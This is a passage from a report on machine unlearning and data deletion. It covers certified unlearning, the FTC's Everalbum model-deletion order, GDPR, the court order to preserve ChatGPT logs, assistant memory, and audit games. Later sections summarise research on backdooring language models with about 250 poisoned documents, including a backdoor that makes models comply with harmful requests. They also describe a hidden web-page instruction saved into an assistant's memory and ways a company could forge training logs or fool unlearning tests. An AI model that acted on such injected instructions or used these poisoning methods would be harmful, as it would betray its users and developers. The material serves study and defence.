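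The networks that Koloskova and colleagues trained from scratch were tiny, with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the larger one needed 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. In another test, they froze a publicly trained image network called ResNet-18 and unlearned only from three new layers on top. Reaching 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 took 32 passes, only two fewer than retraining. They expect very large models to be harder still, because the noise required scales with the number of parameters. Their method also needs the retain set, so a company would still have to keep its training data.

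Newer work has improved accuracy more than the size of the models it can handle. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes several other ways to obtain a certificate for neural networks, including approximate Newton steps. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with deletion requests that come disproportionately from certain groups. In its ResNet-18 experiment, the unlearned model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, differed from the retrained model's by 4.09, compared with 11.20 for an earlier certified method, but the new method took more than three times as long. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as a small language model. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to models that learn one task after another. For these models, the guarantee has to hold after every update and can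 conflict with preserving the earlier tasks.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a three-billion-parameter network in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, but they freeze it and certify removal only from a linear layer on top. Such a layer can sort messages into categories, but a certificate for it doesn't cover a language model that writes replies. No certificate in this group of experiments covers all the weights of a language model.

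Zhao and colleagues also point out that the proofs behind existing certificates assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Over many deletions, rounding errors can make the stored values drift from those the remaining data would give. A model can then solve the stored equations exactly and still be too far from the retrained reference model. They propose calculating an upper limit on that distance before each release, and withholding or repairing any model that might exceed the permitted amount.

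Alkhatib and colleagues object that a model close to a retrained one may still give very different outputs, because small changes in weights can alter behaviour a great deal. This is true of distance between weights, but the objection doesn't apply to the (ε, δ) definition, since T can be the set of all models that give a particular output. However, the definition can't make the retrained reference model itself safe.

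### When similar records remain

In the earlier example, a customer's email address appears in ten letters. If the company finds and deletes only one, SISA fully removes that letter's influence by retraining one shard, but the address remains in the training data through the other nine. Deleting all ten means retraining about eight of the 20 shards on average, if the letters are randomly placed. The company could instead put each customer's letters in a single shard, so that only that shard needs retraining. But then one model would train on all ten copies, and experiments by Noor and colleagues suggest that it would be more likely to memorise the address.

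In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when close variants of a deleted record stay in the training data. They built three image datasets by slightly altering selected pictures, and one question-and-answer dataset by paraphrasing selected entries. For images, they reconstructed training pictures from the model before and after unlearning and measured how closely these resembled the deleted one. For text, they asked the model the deleted question and measured how much its reply overlapped with the correct answer.

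Most methods failed to remove the influence that the deleted record shared with its variants, and the variants helped that influence persist. Retraining from scratch also fell short, although Xu and colleagues tested it only on images because retraining language models takes so much compute. The language models could still answer reworded questions that had never been in the training data.

Retraining meets the formal standard for unlearning by construction. Xu and colleagues conclude that these methods often fail to meet the original definition, which is too strong a claim for retraining. Retraining achieves what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, but a customer who wanted her address gone could still reasonably object to the result.

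Training models to be more robust to small changes consistently improved the results in these experiments. The alternative is to add similar records to the forget set, which requires the company to search all its data for them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is hard to define exactly. A narrow search would miss paraphrases of the customer's letter, while a broad one could delete another customer's complaint about the same delivery.

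## Everalbum and the orders to delete whole models

A regulator can order a developer to destroy a whole model, which avoids having to decide which records the model must unlearn or test whether it has unlearned them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, gave such an order in 2021 to Everalbum, a Californian company with a photo storage app called Ever.

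### From photo albums to face recognition

About 12 million people had installed Everalbum's app, Ever, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. In February 2017, Everalbum added a feature that grouped users' photos by the faces in them. It switched the feature on for every user of the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off. It began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union for permission in May 2018, and everyone else in April 2019. Of the roughly 300,000 people who answered, about a quarter turned face recognition off.

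Meanwhile, to develop its own face recognition technology, the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets, making four training sets between September 2017 and August 2019. It tested and discarded the technology built from the first two, and submitted the technology from the third to NIST for accuracy tests. The user photos in the fourth set came only from people who had agreed to face recognition in the app. Everalbum used the technology from that set in Ever and in the security and payment products it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

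Everalbum also told users that deactivating an account would permanently delete their photos. About 36,000 people deactivated their accounts, but the company kept all their photos until at least October 2019. Its scripts skipped deactivated accounts when collecting faces for training, so of these people, only those who deactivated after a training set was complete could have had their photos in it. For most of the 36,000, the harm was that Everalbum kept their photos.

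### What Everalbum had to destroy

The FTC proposed a settlement in January 2021 and made it final in May. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete:

- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, all face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) from users who had not expressly consented to them
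- within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users, which includes images of their faces.

Everalbum could keep an embedding if the user consented in time, but the rule on models had no such exception. Everalbum therefore had to delete the fourth model, even though the users whose photos went into it had agreed to face recognition. One user's photo among millions was enough to require a model's deletion, so nobody had to measure how much influence the photos had.

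The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading users about their control over face recognition and about the deletion of their photos. Neither charge concerned training, but the order still required the company to delete models. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court, so no judge decided whether the FTC could impose model deletion on a company that refused to settle.

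### A sworn statement as proof

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but it had to identify that obligation and delete the material once the obligation ended. The FTC could also demand records and interview employees. The order didn't require an independent technical test.

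The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, asked for the company's compliance report to be made public, and the FTC (2021) agreed. The company, by then renamed Paravision, signed the report on 5 May 2022. The report covers the deletions in one sentence, which confirms that the company sent the sworn statements on time. The published version, which is partly redacted, doesn't describe how the company deleted the models or looked for copies. Paravision does state in the report that it trained none of the technology it now sells on data from Ever. It lists its data sources as public datasets, employees who consented in writing, and suppliers contractually required to obtain consent.

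The order may have had little effect on the company. Paravision had closed the Ever app in September 2020. JD Supra reported that when the settlement became public, the company said its latest model used no Ever data. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* adds that the company claimed to have already deleted the training data and algorithms. If so, the order mostly prevented it from going back to models it had stopped using.

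### Orders before and since

Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) write that Everalbum was apparently the first case in which the FTC required a company to delete intellectual property developed from improperly obtained data. The law firm Mintz (2024) dates the remedy to 2019, when the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, so Everalbum was the first test of the remedy on a company that still had products to sell.

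Two later cases extended the remedy to WW International and Rite Aid. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data through its Kurbo app without proper parental consent. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to look for shoplifters.

| Case | Payment | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube (2019) | $170 million | The companies kept them |
| Facebook (2019) | $5 billion | The company kept them |
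| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | None | Deletion |
| Everalbum (2021) | None | Deletion |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | $1.5 million | Deletion |
| Rite Aid (2023) | None | Deletion, with an instruction to third parties to delete theirs, and a five-year ban on using face recognition |

In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) criticised the Google and Facebook settlements (penalties in Harvard JOLT Digest) for letting the companies keep technology they had improved with improperly obtained data. He welcomed the FTC's order because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", but regretted that the company paid nothing. The FTC cannot seek civil penalties for a first offence under the section of the law it used. Only a breach of the final order could lead to a fine, of up to $43,280 per violation according to the FTC. Losing the model may therefore be the only serious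 punishment available for a first offence.

The FTC now seems less willing to use this remedy. Law360 reported that in 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he left all options open. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices. In June, after a breach exposed the details of more than 10.1 million students, it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data and limit how long it keeps the rest. The terms reported in Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) concern data and security, not models.

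*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a January 2025 executive order that required agencies to review, and where necessary rescind, actions under the previous administration's AI order that conflict with the new administration's policy. The Everalbum order predates both executive orders and rests on the FTC Act, so this requirement doesn't affect it.

### The European question: does the model contain personal data?

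In the EU, people can demand deletion without waiting for a regulator to bring a case. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to erase someone's personal data without undue delay if, for example, the company processed it unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The article doesn't mention models, so its effect on them depends partly on whether a model's weights count as personal data.

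The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. A regulator can treat a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, and an insignificant risk that queries could produce such data, even by accident. The regulator must judge each model separately and consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model that revealed real customers' phone numbers at the highest rates Noor and colleagues measured would fail this test.

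The FTC's order applied to models because of how they were trained, whereas the Board's test is whether someone can get personal data out of a model. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later use. The FTC's order would have required Everalbum to destroy such a model. European regulators can still penalise the unlawful training, and the Board accepts that they may order a developer to erase a whole dataset or model if erasing part of the data isn't possible and the measure is proportionate.

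Later developments could narrow these duties. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes may not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the people it describes. The case wasn't about AI, but a company that receives only a model's weights could try the same argument. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed GDPR changes covering sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in a model despite efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from disclosing it.

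The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, may give developers other reasons to use unlearning. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, identify six: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks on confidential data, removing poisoned data, limiting other harmful outputs, and complying with copyright law. They leave out the GDPR because others have covered it. In each area they look for gaps between what the law may require and what current methods can do. To improve accuracy, for example, a developer must first find the mislabelled records, and studies disagree about whether removing only some of them helps or harms.

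Marino and colleagues interpret the Act's data-governance rules for high-risk systems as applying to the dataset, so unlearning can't cure a breach. They are unsure whether a developer that repairs its dataset must also remove the old data's effects from existing models. If lawmakers or courts decide that it must, developers will need either a reliable unlearning method or the money to retrain.

### Deletion compared with unlearning

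Model deletion is more certain than approximate unlearning. Once every copy is gone, no prompt or further training can recover the data from it, and an auditor doesn't need a retrained reference for comparison. But deletion also destroys everything the model learned from lawful data. That loss is limited for a specialised face recognition model, but deleting a general-purpose language model could mean throwing away an entire training run because of a few people's records. Exact methods such as SISA training would waste less, but only if the developer had adopted them before training.

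Deleting the whole model is also a better deterrent than unlearning. If a company only has to unlearn the data when a regulator catches it, it can profit from the data until then and lose little afterwards. But the threat of deletion weakens as a model ages. Everalbum compiled its last dataset in August 2019, and the order became final 21 months later, by which time the company said it had a replacement. A fine based on the company's earnings from the model would still be a substantial penalty after the model became obsolete.

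Copies are a problem for both remedies. The Everalbum order bound the company, its staff and anyone working with it who knew of the order, but it didn't specifically require the company to recall software from customers. The Rite Aid order's instruction for third parties to delete their copies is an improvement, but it depends on the company knowing who has them.

Derived models are harder to classify. If Everalbum had trained a new model on the old one's outputs, it could have argued that the new model used Ever's photos only indirectly and so wasn't "developed" using them. Cambridge Analytica had to delete any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data, which covers such a model more clearly. Future orders should name models that start from the old model's weights or are trained on its outputs, because otherwise a developer could keep much of what the order was supposed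 to remove.

Deleting the whole model therefore suits a specialised model built largely on improperly obtained data. It is excessive when the problem is a few people's records in a general model, unless the developer has no other way to stop the model from revealing them.

### Forging a training history

Destroying the old model doesn't prove that its replacement wasn't trained on the same photos. Paravision stated that it hadn't trained its current technology on Ever's photos, and a sceptical regulator might have asked for the training log. The log could list the examples used in each step and the resulting change in the weights, so that an auditor could repeat the steps and check that they produce the final model.

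A developer can forge such a log because different examples can change the weights in the same way. Suppose each training step averages the effects of two photos. A user's photo would raise one weight by 2 and a second photo would leave it unchanged, so the step raises the weight by 1. Two other photos that would raise it by 0.5 and 1.5 also give an average of 1. The developer trains on the first pair but records the second pair in the log. An auditor who repeats the logged step gets the same change in the weight and finds no record of the user's photo.

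A real model has many weights, and the substitute examples must match the effect on all of them at once. Alkhatib and colleagues restate a theorem that shows suitable substitutes exist under certain conditions. The developer must be able to choose the examples in each step and draw new ones indefinitely. The theorem doesn't show that finding the substitutes would be practical for a large language model.

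Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that being indistinguishable from a retrained model is an ineffective goal for unlearning. That goes too far, because a developer that honestly retrains without the data does remove the data's influence, even if it can't prove this to anyone else. The theorem is a stronger argument against accepting a log that the developer wrote after receiving the deletion request. A regulator could require developers to deposit a cryptographic hash of the log during training, before they know whose data they will have to delete. If they later rewrote the log, it would no longer match the deposited hash.

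Alkhatib and colleagues prefer to test the model's outputs, which does not rely on a training history that could be forged. Such tests could help to show that a model no longer reveals someone's data, but not that a company complied with an order like Everalbum's, which was based on how the company had built its models. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection under the GDPR, which regulates the processing of personal data and not only what a model outputs.

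A company can also cheat on tests of the model's behaviour. In one kind of test, a user adds a hidden marker to her data before the company trains on it, then checks after deletion whether the model still reacts to the marker. A company that recognised the marker could train the model to ignore it and keep everything else the model had learned from her data. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) presents two methods that let a company pass both marker tests and checks that repeat the training, while the model retains information it was supposed to forget.

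### How often to inspect

A regulator therefore has to rely on imperfect tests of companies that have a reason to cheat. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as a game between an operator, who runs the AI system, and an auditor. The operator chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by the ε from the definition of certified removal. A smaller ε means more thorough removal but costs the model more accuracy. The auditor chooses a number of inspections, m, and fines the operator if any of them fails. An operator that fails must also unlearn to a required level. Leaving out a small correction for testing errors, the chance of catching the operator is:

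1 − e^(−mε)

At ε = 0.1, one inspection catches the operator about 10% of the time, and ten inspections catch it 63% of the time.

Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection. If the operator chooses ε = 0.2, the auditor gets the most fine revenue, after costs, from about seven inspections, which have a 75% chance of catching the operator. If the operator is more careless and chooses ε = 0.5, the worse compliance is easier to detect, so about five inspections are best, and they have a 90% chance of catching the operator.

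Lin and colleagues show that operators unlearn less thoroughly as the share of data they must delete grows, because each improvement in unlearning then reduces accuracy more. When fines are high and requests are numerous, the auditor's best response is therefore to inspect less as requests increase. In their simulation with a fine of 20, inspections began to fall when requests covered 4.5% of the training data. Higher fines improved compliance, but with diminishing returns.

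This result describes what is best for an auditor that counts fines as income. It doesn't mean that people's data is safer, since unlearning gets weaker as inspections fall. The finding that auditors do better if they announce the number of inspections in advance has the same problem. When the auditor cares enough about revenue relative to compliance, announcing leads to fewer inspections and weaker unlearning.

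Honest operators are also punished under this model. The simulations set the required level at ε = 0.1, but an operator that meets it would still fail 63% of the time with ten inspections, because the formula makes no allowance for compliance. Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor has the best possible test and that the inspections are independent, though they acknowledge that tests of the same model may make related errors. If they do, ten inspections could reveal little more than one.

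There is little evidence from real systems. Lin and colleagues fit the model to a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training examples. They also compare the EU with China. Some EU regulators have increased audits as requests rose, while China, which has higher fines, required less frequent audits in 2025. They cite a finding that only 1.3% of EU regulators' investigations between 2018 and 2023 led to fines. Both policies fit the model's predictions, but China may have reduced audits for other reasons, such as to save companies money.

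The game also leaves out evidence from outside the model. The FTC's complaint against Everalbum describes when the company compiled each dataset, which users it excluded and where it used the results. Investigators couldn't have learned most of this by testing the finished model, so powers to demand records and interview employees may help a regulator more than further inspections of the weights.

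## The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Investigators can only demand records that still exist. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop erasing ChatGPT conversations, including those users had chosen to delete. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers had brought similar cases. The publishers accuse OpenAI of copying millions of articles to train its models and of letting ChatGPT repeat the text to users. OpenAI argues that training on the articles is fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

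The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the records of what it had written to users, to show how often it had repeated articles. Experiments on the current product couldn't show this because OpenAI had added a filter to block such repetition. The logs are the main evidence of what users received from earlier versions.

### Why deleted chats might matter

At a conference in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve all its logs. She asked whether OpenAI could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, but by May it hadn't told her whether it would keep these chats without an order. The publishers meanwhile argued that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output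 log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, and it argued that the relatively few it deleted would add nothing useful. Wang refused three days later in a second *Order* (2025). OpenAI hadn't explained why the deleted chats would resemble the ones it kept, and she had already raised the case of a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence.

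Deleting even a small share of conversations could destroy much of the evidence. Suppose users had 100 million chats and deleted 1 million of them. If 0.01% of the remaining chats contained copied articles, 9,900 chats with such evidence would survive. But if people who had got around the paywall were especially likely to delete their chats, the rate among the deleted chats might be 1%, or 10,000 chats. The deletions would then have destroyed about half the evidence, and no one could detect the loss from a random sample of the surviving chats.

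OpenAI called the publishers' argument speculation. In June, OpenAI (2025) objected to the district judge, arguing that the order forced it to abandon its promise to let users control what it kept. Judge Sidney Stein declined to overrule Wang, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

Wang's concern was reasonable, but it didn't require keeping every deleted chat. A random sample of the chats due for deletion would have shown whether they differed from the others, and OpenAI could have erased the rest on schedule. Wang herself invited the two sides to propose limits on the order or a way to make this comparison.

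### Which users the order covered

Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order's effect on users depended on which product they used. The table gives the retention periods he listed.

| Product | OpenAI's usual practice | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Removes a deleted chat from the account at once and from its systems within 30 days | Yes |
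| ChatGPT Team | Removes deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Lets the customer's administrators set the period, and removes deleted chats within 30 days | No |
| API, through which businesses build their own products on OpenAI's models | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with a zero-retention agreement | Never logs inputs or outputs | No |

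Lightcap wrote that the order didn't change OpenAI's policies on training. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data, and consumers can choose whether it uses their chats to improve its models. OpenAI kept the chats it would otherwise have deleted, storing them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025), which the US District Court for the Southern District of New York entered in October, still requires OpenAI to store the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI may therefore still hold a chat that a Canadian user deleted in June 2025, but it no longer has to keep one deleted by a user in France. The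 order sets no date for destroying the stored chats.

OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains, wherever the users were. Most of the domains appear to be small news sites, so the publishers may suspect them of using ChatGPT to rewrite articles.

### What the publishers received

The publishers' main sample consists of 20 million consumer conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI picked them at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. In October 2025, Lightcap wrote that OpenAI would not "at this time" hand over the deleted chats from April to September that it was storing.

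OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, but Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, writes that they first requested 120 million and accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats involving the publishers' work. Wang rejected this in November and later ordered OpenAI to give the same sample to the authors suing it in a related class action. OpenAI (2025) challenged that order too.

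Stein upheld the ruling in the publishers' case on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. Even chats without copied text were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' articles, which affects the fair use defence. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but considered the safeguards adequate, because the sample was a small fraction of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the material. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, since users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI.

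That last point is weaker for deleted chats. Someone who sends a message to a company that promises to erase it on request has agreed to less than someone who leaves it in an account for years. If the publishers ask for the chats stored under the preservation order, a judge should give the users' interests more weight than Stein gave them here.

Removing identifying details was also difficult. A chat about a rare illness, a workplace and a divorce can identify its author without containing a name, but redacting everything that might help to identify someone makes the chat useless as evidence. On 15 January, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and redact less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New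 York Times' lawsuit* states that the company has complied with the order to produce the sample.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced the filter, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. These were anonymous conversations that had only recently come to light, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026).

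### The dispute over missing logs

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and continued to delete logs after Wang ordered it to stop. They also accuse it of replacing millions of the logs they had requested for the sample of 20 million. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to tell the jury that the full logs would have shown ChatGPT repeating their articles on a substantial scale.

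An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and said that the publishers were trying to invade the privacy of people with no connection to the case, the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August, OpenAI argued in court that it hadn't violated a preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

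At the start of November, the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, in which a judge decides issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI's timeline of the case lists no decision on the July motion.

If the court grants the motion, missing logs will count against the company that deleted them. Other developers could respond by keeping more data whenever they expect a lawsuit, and large AI companies expect one most of the time. A company can reduce this risk by publishing a fixed deletion schedule and, once someone sues, promptly suspending it for a limited set of data.

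### What logs can reveal about misuse

Operators have their own reasons to keep conversations. Fifty requests for help with code from the same account over a month may show that someone is building malware, even if each one looks harmless by itself. An operator that erases each conversation immediately can still block individual requests, but it can't find the pattern later. EN 304 223 requires operators to log user actions partly for this reason.

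A mass shooting in Canada shows why it matters what a company does with such information. In June 2025, OpenAI closed an account for violent content but didn't tell the police, because it judged that the content didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. The user returned with a second account and, in February 2026, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case.

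OpenAI had enough information to close the account, so a longer retention period would not by itself have led to a warning. The records matter more now as evidence. A central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT replied to a user who identified as a minor and described mental health problems. Without the conversations, the court would have to rely on people's recollections or try to recreate the replies with a later model. The account was closed while the preservation order was in force, so the order probably protected its chats from deletion, though OpenAI may have kept them anyway for security reasons.

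The same records can become public. OpenAI asked the California court to keep the conversations sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. She let OpenAI redact only one person's name and passages that could help someone make explosives or other weapons. A court can also order a company to release chats that an ordinary user assumed were private.

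### How long to keep a conversation

Stored chats are valuable to thieves too. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the company as one of the most targeted organisations in the world and warned against giving the data to outside lawyers and consultants. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument, but each additional copy does give attackers another place to look. A store of deleted chats may be especially attractive to them because it holds what people most wanted to remove.

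Stuckey also wrote that OpenAI was developing encryption that would prevent even the company from reading users' messages. Automated systems would look for danger, and a small team would see only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. If OpenAI had no key to the chats, it couldn't give a court readable copies. It also couldn't search them if the police learned of a planned attack that the automated systems had missed.

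Zero-retention agreements involve a similar trade-off. A hospital that uses OpenAI's API under such an agreement leaves nothing on OpenAI's servers for a thief or a court to obtain. But if the model gives a patient dangerous advice, only the hospital's own logs can show what the model wrote. The agreement therefore leaves the customer to decide what to retain, and the customer may have fewer security staff than OpenAI.

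Thirty days is a reasonable default for ordinary chats, but it is short for investigating a patient attacker. Operators can keep less sensitive information, such as timestamps, longer than the text, as Sotiropoulos recommends. They can also keep flagged conversations longer than the rest. OpenAI reserves the right to keep deleted consumer chats beyond 30 days for security reasons, but Lightcap's summary gives no maximum. A published limit would let users know how long their deleted chats might be kept, and would hinder investigators little if they could extend it for an open case.

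### What the delete button removes

An AI system can store what a user tells it in places other than conversation logs. Suppose a woman tells a shopping assistant about her nut allergy and her new address, then presses "delete" a month later. By then, the operator has logged the conversation, and the assistant has saved both details to its memory for future use. If she allowed training on her chats, the operator may also have used the conversation to fine-tune the model.

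The operator can find the log by its account and conversation number and erase it, along with any backups. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from her account immediately, but OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove it from its systems. A court order can stop that removal before it happens, and she may see no difference on her screen.

The memory is stored separately from the chat, so erasing the chat doesn't remove it unless the developer has linked the two. Many assistants keep such records in a retrieval database. The system cuts text into short passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the woman asks for a cake recipe, the system computes an embedding for her question, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the model's prompt. To make the assistant forget her allergy, the operator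 has to delete both the passage and its embedding. The model no longer receives that passage, and an engineer can check the deletion by searching the database.

Erasing a chat is harder when the assistant has reused its contents in other memories. It may have summarised several conversations in one note, or used the address to write a delivery plan that it also saved. Deleting the original passage would leave the note or the plan in place. The developer can avoid this by labelling every memory with the conversations it came from, then deleting or rewriting any that depend on an erased chat.

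Persistent memory is also a security problem. If the assistant reads a web page on which an attacker has hidden the instruction "always recommend this shop", it may save that instruction as if it were the user's preference. If the memory survives after the conversation is deleted, the assistant will still retrieve the instruction in later chats. The operator must find and remove the memory itself, which requires knowing when the assistant created it and from which source.

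Deleting a conversation does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Deletion can keep the conversation out of the next training run, provided the operator also removes it from any dataset already prepared.

The operator should therefore trace the copies of the woman's chat in her memories and in a training dataset before it erases the log. Otherwise, it may lose the conversation number that connects the chat to those copies.

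## Poisoned training data: removing it, and deletion requests used as attacks

Sometimes an attacker planted the data that a developer needs to remove. Language models learn from text collected across the public web, where anyone can publish a page, so no developer can vouch for all of it. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). The experiment showed that an attacker could install a backdoor by planting 250 documents, whether the model was small or more than 20 times larger.

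### 250 documents

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

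The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To detect it, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. It rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 tokens of the largest model's training data.

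The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data in two other tests. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning, made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A bigger corpus therefore helps the attacker, who has more places to plant poisoned text but doesn't need to plant more of it.

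The experiment doesn't show that such a backdoor would remain in a released model, because Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through the safety training that developers do before release. Earlier studies found conflicting evidence on whether backdoors survive that training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may take more documents to install.

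### When the developer has found all the poison

Suppose a developer discovers the attack after training and has a complete list of the poisoned examples. Retraining without them would work but might cost millions. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether eight approximate unlearning methods could do the job with at most 10% of the original training compute. They used ResNet-18, trained to classify the small images in CIFAR-10, and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In most tests, they poisoned 1.5% of the training data, using four kinds of attack:

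- targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify particular images
- a backdoor, which makes it misjudge reviews that contain a chosen word
- indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers its accuracy in general
- Gaussian poisoning, which adds faint random noise to training examples and does no harm, but leaves a trace that researchers can measure.

No method removed all four types of poison. Continuing to train on the retain set gave the best result. After indiscriminate poisoning with 1,250 images, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, but it usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poisoning. Some methods made the damage worse. Rebuilding only the last layers of the same poisoned network reduced its accuracy to 43.3%, and gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the forget set, reduced it to 10%, the same as guessing. Gradient ascent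 did help against targeted poisoning of the image model, though not of GPT-2. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumes that the developer has found all the poison, reports that results vary widely with the type and setting of the attack.

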